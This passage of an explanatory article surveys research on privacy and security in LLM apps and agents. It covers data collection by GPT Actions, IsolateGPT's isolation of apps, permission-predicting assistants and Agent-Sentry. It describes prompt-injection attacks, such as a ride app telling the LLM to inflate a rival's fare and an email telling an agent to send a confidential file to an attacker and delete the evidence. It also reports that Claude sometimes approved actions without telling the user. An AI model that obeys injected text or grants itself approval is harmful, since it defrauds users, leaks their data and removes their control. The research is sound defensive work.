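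Developers describe each piece of data an Action needs in its specification, so the team could study data collection without running the Actions. But developers use different words for the same thing. One might ask for "city, state" and another, in French, for the name of a municipality. Three researchers sorted 1,000 descriptions into data types, starting from Google's list for Android apps. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify all 40,261 descriptions, showing it the five most similar labelled examples for each one.

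GPT-4o at first put 35% of the descriptions under "other". The team added types until the scheme had 145 types in 24 categories and covered 92% of the descriptions. In a check of 2,013 randomly chosen descriptions, the classifier picked the right type about 92% of the time.

Half of the Actions collected five or more items of data, and a fifth collected ten or more. Third-party Actions collected 6% more on average than those belonging to the GPT's creator. OpenAI prohibited the collection of passwords and other security credentials, yet 9.1% of GPTs with Actions (roughly 500, or 0.4% of the whole sample) collected them. Most of these collected API keys, the codes that programs use to log in to a service, and only 0.7% of GPTs with Actions collected passwords.

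The team also found advertising services like those on the web. Healthy Chef, a GPT that suggests recipes, contained one Action that looked up recipes and another, Adzedek, that served ads. The recipe Action received the user's ingredients and dietary preferences, while Adzedek received the entire query, including health information. Another advertising Action, AdIntelli, appeared in 3.5% of GPTs with Actions, so it could track users across GPTs.

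Actions in the same GPT share one conversation, as plugins did, and can read each other's data or influence each other. In 2024, about 91% of GPTs with Actions had only one, which limited this exposure. Wu and colleagues compared this to the early web, when few sites embedded third parties and those sites embedded only a few.

### What users could find out

ChatGPT asks for a user's consent before a GPT contacts an outside service. But according to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (2025), users usually don't know why the GPT is making the request or which data it will send. Privacy policies could provide this information. OpenAI required one for every Action but not for the GPT as a whole, and ChatGPT did not show users which Actions a GPT contained.

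Wu and colleagues retrieved a policy file for 94% of Actions, though some of these files were empty and others contained only a tracking pixel. They used an LLM to pick out the sentences about data collection and compare each with the data the Action requested. The policies omitted most types of data the Actions requested.

The paper reports that only 5.8% of Actions clearly disclosed their data collection. But some of its examples of such Actions have only vague disclosures, such as a general reference to "user data", so the 5.8% appears to include any Action whose policy covered everything it collected, even loosely. The true share may also be higher, because about 13% of the problems the LLM flagged in a hand-checked sample were false alarms, and a single false alarm is enough to exclude an Action from the 5.8%. Neither point changes the broader finding that most policies were incomplete.

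### OpenAI's current rules

In December 2025, OpenAI began accepting a new generation of third-party apps and said it would review each one before listing it (VentureBeat, 2025). The apps use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting LLMs to outside tools. In mid-2026, OpenAI renamed the app directory "Plugins", according to Alpic (2026), a company that works with such apps. The new plugins are packages that can combine apps with written instructions for particular tasks.

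Under OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, developers may not tell the LLM to prefer their plugin over others or to use it more broadly than its purpose and the user's intent require. Expedia's 2023 instruction would break both rules. AMZPRO's instruction is a less clear case because plugins must stay within the task the user has authorised, but OpenAI does not specifically prohibit instructions that change the language of ChatGPT's other answers.

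The rules on data cover many of the problems that Wu and colleagues found. Developers must collect as little data as possible and may not request the full conversation history, passwords, API keys or protected health information. They may not serve ads, which would exclude services such as Adzedek. They must also publish a privacy policy that lists the types of personal data they collect, why they collect it and who receives it.

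How much these rules help will depend on enforcement, since OpenAI already prohibited collecting passwords when Wu and colleagues found GPTs doing it. Review before listing is a stronger safeguard than OpenAI's earlier position that it might not review GPTs at all. OpenAI has also made technical changes. Its *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) explains that the company keeps login credentials out of the text the LLM processes, so that a prompt injection is less likely to expose them.

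Developers' wording still influences the LLM. According to a list of updates from OpenAI (2026), ChatGPT now reads general instructions from an app's server as well as the descriptions of its individual tools. Organisations can also add custom apps that OpenAI has not vetted. OpenAI screens their prompts, blocks known malicious domains and designs ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before such an app changes anything. It still advises organisations not to connect a custom server unless they know and fully trust the application behind it.

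## Designing safer AI agents: isolation and permissions

The plugin study recommended that LLM platforms run each app in a separate environment. To find out whether this was practical, Iqbal, Roesner and Kohno worked with Yuhao Wu and Ning Zhang on IsolateGPT, a prototype that separates apps but still lets them work together. Wu led the project, originally called SecGPT, and the team presented it in February 2025 at NDSS, a computer security conference.

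### How IsolateGPT works

*ISOLATEGPT* (Wu, Roesner and colleagues, 2024) compares LLM platforms to early web browsers. Browsers at first relied on access rules such as the same-origin policy. When these proved inadequate, browser makers turned to separate processes, most recently through Chrome's Site Isolation.

LLM apps are harder to separate than websites because they exchange ordinary language, which software can't reliably screen. They also need more from outside their own environment, such as details from the user's earlier conversations and help from other apps, so sealing them off completely would make them safe but not very useful.

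IsolateGPT therefore has a central hub and a separate environment, called a spoke, for each app. Every spoke runs as its own process, with its own LLM and its own memory. Suppose a user asks to email a report from a cloud drive:

1. An LLM in the hub reads the request and the descriptions of the available apps. It plans to use the email app, with help from the cloud drive app.
2. The hub opens a spoke for the email app. With the user's permission, it passes on the request and any stored data the app needs.
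3. The email app's LLM works out that it needs a file and asks the hub for that function. It does not learn which app will provide the file.
4. The hub replies with a fixed format for the request and another for the answer.
5. The email spoke sends its request in that format. The hub relays it to the drive app's spoke and returns the answer, and the user approves the exchange in each direction.
6. The user confirms before the email goes out.

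Ordinary programs carry the messages between the hub and the spokes, because an LLM doing this would be vulnerable to prompt injection. These programs discard any message in the wrong format. This check is enough for a date or a whole number, but free text could hide malicious instructions, and the researchers knew of no foolproof way to detect them automatically. The user therefore has to check messages that contain free text. The hub compares each request with the plan it made before any app ran, and warns the user if the request was not in it.

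The researchers compared IsolateGPT with VanillaGPT, a system they built with the same features but no isolation. Both used OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, a user wanted the cheaper ride from two ride-hailing apps the researchers had written, Metro Hail and Quick Ride. Quick Ride included an instruction for the LLM to add $10 to Metro Hail's fare. In VanillaGPT, one LLM handled both apps and followed the instruction. If Metro Hail charged $20 and Quick Ride $25, for example, the user would see fares of $30 and $25 and choose Quick Ride, the more expensive ride.

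The same attack failed in IsolateGPT. Only Quick Ride's own LLM received the instruction, and it had no access to Metro Hail's fare. A third spoke, which contained an LLM but no app, compared the two prices.

Isolation also helped when no one was attacking. In another test, a user told a medical appointment app about recent heart surgery and later asked a travel app to book a flight to Paris. The travel app's description vaguely called for any personal information already on record, and VanillaGPT included the heart surgery in the booking. IsolateGPT asked the user for permission before sharing anything. The user refused and then had to type in the details the booking needed.

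### Testing IsolateGPT

Wu and colleagues also ran 1,598 attack cases, about two-thirds of them from an existing benchmark. The attacks were designed to take over another app, steal its data, or steal data from the platform's memory. In VanillaGPT, 20.2% succeeded. Many of the others failed because GPT-4 recognised the malicious instruction. IsolateGPT showed a permission request in 7.6% of cases, always with a warning.

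These two percentages measure different things. The 7.6% is the share of attacks that reached the user, about 120 cases, and their success would depend on the user's answer. The researchers did not test how people respond to the warnings, and their instructions for reproducing the case studies assume that users refuse. They also did not report how often the hub warns about legitimate requests. Frequent false alarms could teach people to ignore the warnings.

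IsolateGPT does not address attacks within a single app. A malicious email could still take over the email app that reads it, and IsolateGPT is designed only to stop the attack from spreading to other apps. In one test, an email told the LLM to send the attacker a confidential file from Google Drive and delete the evidence. VanillaGPT did both. In IsolateGPT, the Gmail app could not reach Google Drive without the user's consent.

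Isolation did not make the system less capable. On tasks that required apps to work together, both systems gave the right final answer 95% of the time. Isolation made the system slower, but by less than 30% for 75.73% of the 103 test queries. That percentage depends heavily on the choice of queries, since 62 of them used one app or none. The table shows the average times Wu and colleagues measured.

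| Type of query | Queries | VanillaGPT | IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No app | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One app | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several apps | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Several apps that share data | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Average times roughly doubled when a query used several apps, which is when isolation matters most. The researchers approved every permission request automatically in these tests, so the times don't include the time a person would take to read and decide on each request. On a sample of a tenth of the queries, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run. But the prototype was not optimised for speed, and it started every spoke from scratch. For comparison, the researchers cite Gazelle, an early browser with isolated processes, which had an overhead of nearly 44% when loading a website.

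### Predicting what users will allow

IsolateGPT lets users approve an exchange once, for a session or permanently, but requires approval every time before an irreversible step such as a purchase. Michael and Roesner (2026) surveyed 21 proposed systems in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. They class IsolateGPT as one of only three that rely on users to judge requests as they arise, and warn that people often grant too much when prompts overwhelm them.

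The team's next project tried to reduce the number of permission prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proposed an assistant that learns from a user's past decisions and answers some requests on the user's behalf. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026.

To see how people make these decisions, the researchers recruited 205 adults in the United States and later removed two for invalid responses. Participants imagined they were training a personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, from booking travel to filing taxes, they decided whether it could share certain data with a particular tool. They could allow or refuse the sharing, either permanently or for that occasion only. In five scenarios, the assistant also asked for data the task did not need.

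Participants were more cautious about finance, where they chose "always" for 22.2% of requests, than about entertainment, where they chose it for 55.6%. Even so, 97% shared unnecessary data at least once. They shared such data 78.2% of the time when they mistakenly thought the task needed it, and about 38% of the time when they correctly judged it unnecessary. The researchers took the first figure as a sign that people tend to believe the agent, although participants may have made the same mistake on their own.

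Individual participants were often consistent within a subject such as entertainment, and people who saw the same requests often answered alike. The researchers used a different prediction method to exploit each pattern:

- In-context learning gives an LLM examples in its prompt instead of retraining it. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini a user's earlier decisions, along with their age group, education, gender, and attitudes to AI and privacy. The model then predicted the user's next decision and rated its own confidence.
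- Collaborative filtering, which online shops use to recommend products, predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. It works only for types of data that it has seen before.

The combined system adds the most confident predictions from collaborative filtering to the LLM's prompt as extra examples. When the researchers added all the predictions, accuracy fell.

The combined system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% with no history for a user, and a history of one to four queries raised it by 10.8 percentage points. About 69.3% of the decisions in the data were to share, so always sharing would have been slightly more accurate than the system with no user history, but it would also have granted every request that people refused.

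Accuracy rose to 94.4% for high-confidence predictions, but these covered only 25.9% of requests, and the user would have to decide the rest. Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better at its strictest setting, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of requests. The main advantage of adding an LLM is therefore the ability to handle new types of data.

All these figures come from "always" and "never" answers. The researchers left out cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again, which made up more than half of the answers about data that tasks needed. The assistant might therefore save users fewer decisions than the coverage figures suggest.

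### When the assistant gets it wrong

An assistant that wrongly grants a request may release data that no one can retrieve, which is worse than the inconvenience of a wrong refusal. When the system had to decide every case, it granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. About 7% of all the permissions it granted were wrong.

The errors varied considerably between people. The system made no wrongful grants for 37.2% of users, but it was 49% accurate for one person who shared freely in some areas and refused in others. It was most likely to grant access wrongly for social apps. It was too restrictive with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that users had allowed. When collaborative filtering supplied a wrong prediction, the LLM usually repeated it.

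Accuracy here means agreement with the user, so a perfectly accurate assistant would also overshare as the user does. It is also unclear how well the system would handle a dishonest tool, because according to the paper, most of its analyses consider only data that the task needed. This would exclude the excessive requests such a tool might make.

The conference's published meta-review lists no specific concerns but calls the design of the prediction model "preliminary". Wu and colleagues describe the assistant as a proof of concept and leave open how an agent would enforce the predictions and how users would correct or revoke them. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) similarly conclude that this approach depends on how much of a user's preferences the system has captured and on the user's input.

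Kohno and Roesner have continued this line of research with Janus, a framework for testing ways to involve users in permission decisions. They and their co-authors used it to compare six permission assistant designs, according to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab's *Security, Privacy, and Safety for Agentic AI Systems*.

Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for approval of every action that required permission and offered no way to approve actions in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Anthropic's Claude sometimes let an LLM approve an action without telling the user, even when the user had chosen "Needs approval".

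### Learning an agent's normal behaviour

Agent-Sentry is designed to catch prompt injections even when an agent does only one job, such as managing email. Rohan Sequeira of the University of Southern California led the project, and Iqbal is a co-author. The system learns from an agent's past runs which actions are normal and where the data in them usually comes from (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026). It blocks actions that look malicious and allows those that look normal. For unclear cases, it checks sensitive values such as account numbers against those in earlier legitimate runs, and uses an LLM to judge whatever remains. In tests on recorded runs from two public benchmarks, it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. It could still miss a fake invoice that looked just like a real one, and it does not try to stop an injection that changes only what the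 agent tells the user.

### Iqbal's views and plans for the web

In his public statements, Iqbal emphasizes the unreliability of AI models more than malicious developers. When his group presented IsolateGPT, he said users could not trust LLM-based systems "because they are simply unreliable", according to WashU's *‘IsolateGPT’ to make LLM-based agents more secure*.

He developed the point in a talk on 1 April 2026 at Stanford Security Lunch, a weekly series. Alan Karp (2026) forwarded the abstract in *Tremendously capable, Trivially Susceptible*. In it, Iqbal argues that agents are still computing systems at their core, so designers can adapt established security principles to them. He also calls meaningful human oversight "essential" because today's generative AI models remain unreliable.

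IsolateGPT supports the first argument, since isolation, a principle from browsers and operating systems, did stop attacks from spreading between apps. The permission study shows how difficult the second could be in practice. Participants often approved unnecessary requests even though every permission question warned that the assistant or its tools might ask for too much. Meaningful oversight will probably require giving users fewer and clearer decisions.

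Iqbal's CAREER award provides $587,043 over five years to apply some of these ideas to the web. He thinks the web's security problems come partly from features that engineers added piecemeal as it grew from simple documents into applications such as online banking. Tracking cookies, for example, developed from a way for websites to remember visitors between requests. He told Miller that as AI becomes part of the web, such problems may become more common and attackers may exploit them more often.

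Research by Roesner and David Kohlbrenner supports this concern. According to the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab, they found that a prompt injection could use an AI agent in a browser to get around the same-origin policy, and they demonstrated a full attack on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser.

Iqbal plans to strengthen the existing web and add interfaces made for agents. Today, an agent ordering medicine has to find the right page and click the right buttons, and it may fail at any step. He also wants people to be able to audit what AI companies do with the data that passes through their agents.

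Any solution would have to work for nearly 1.5 billion websites, so Iqbal proposes using AI to update them to stricter standards. The project would then depend on the kind of technology he considers unreliable, and Miller's article does not explain how anyone would check the changes. The award also funds teaching. Iqbal plans to revise computer science courses to treat machine learning as one component of a software system, and to teach secure web programming to students from school age to graduate level.
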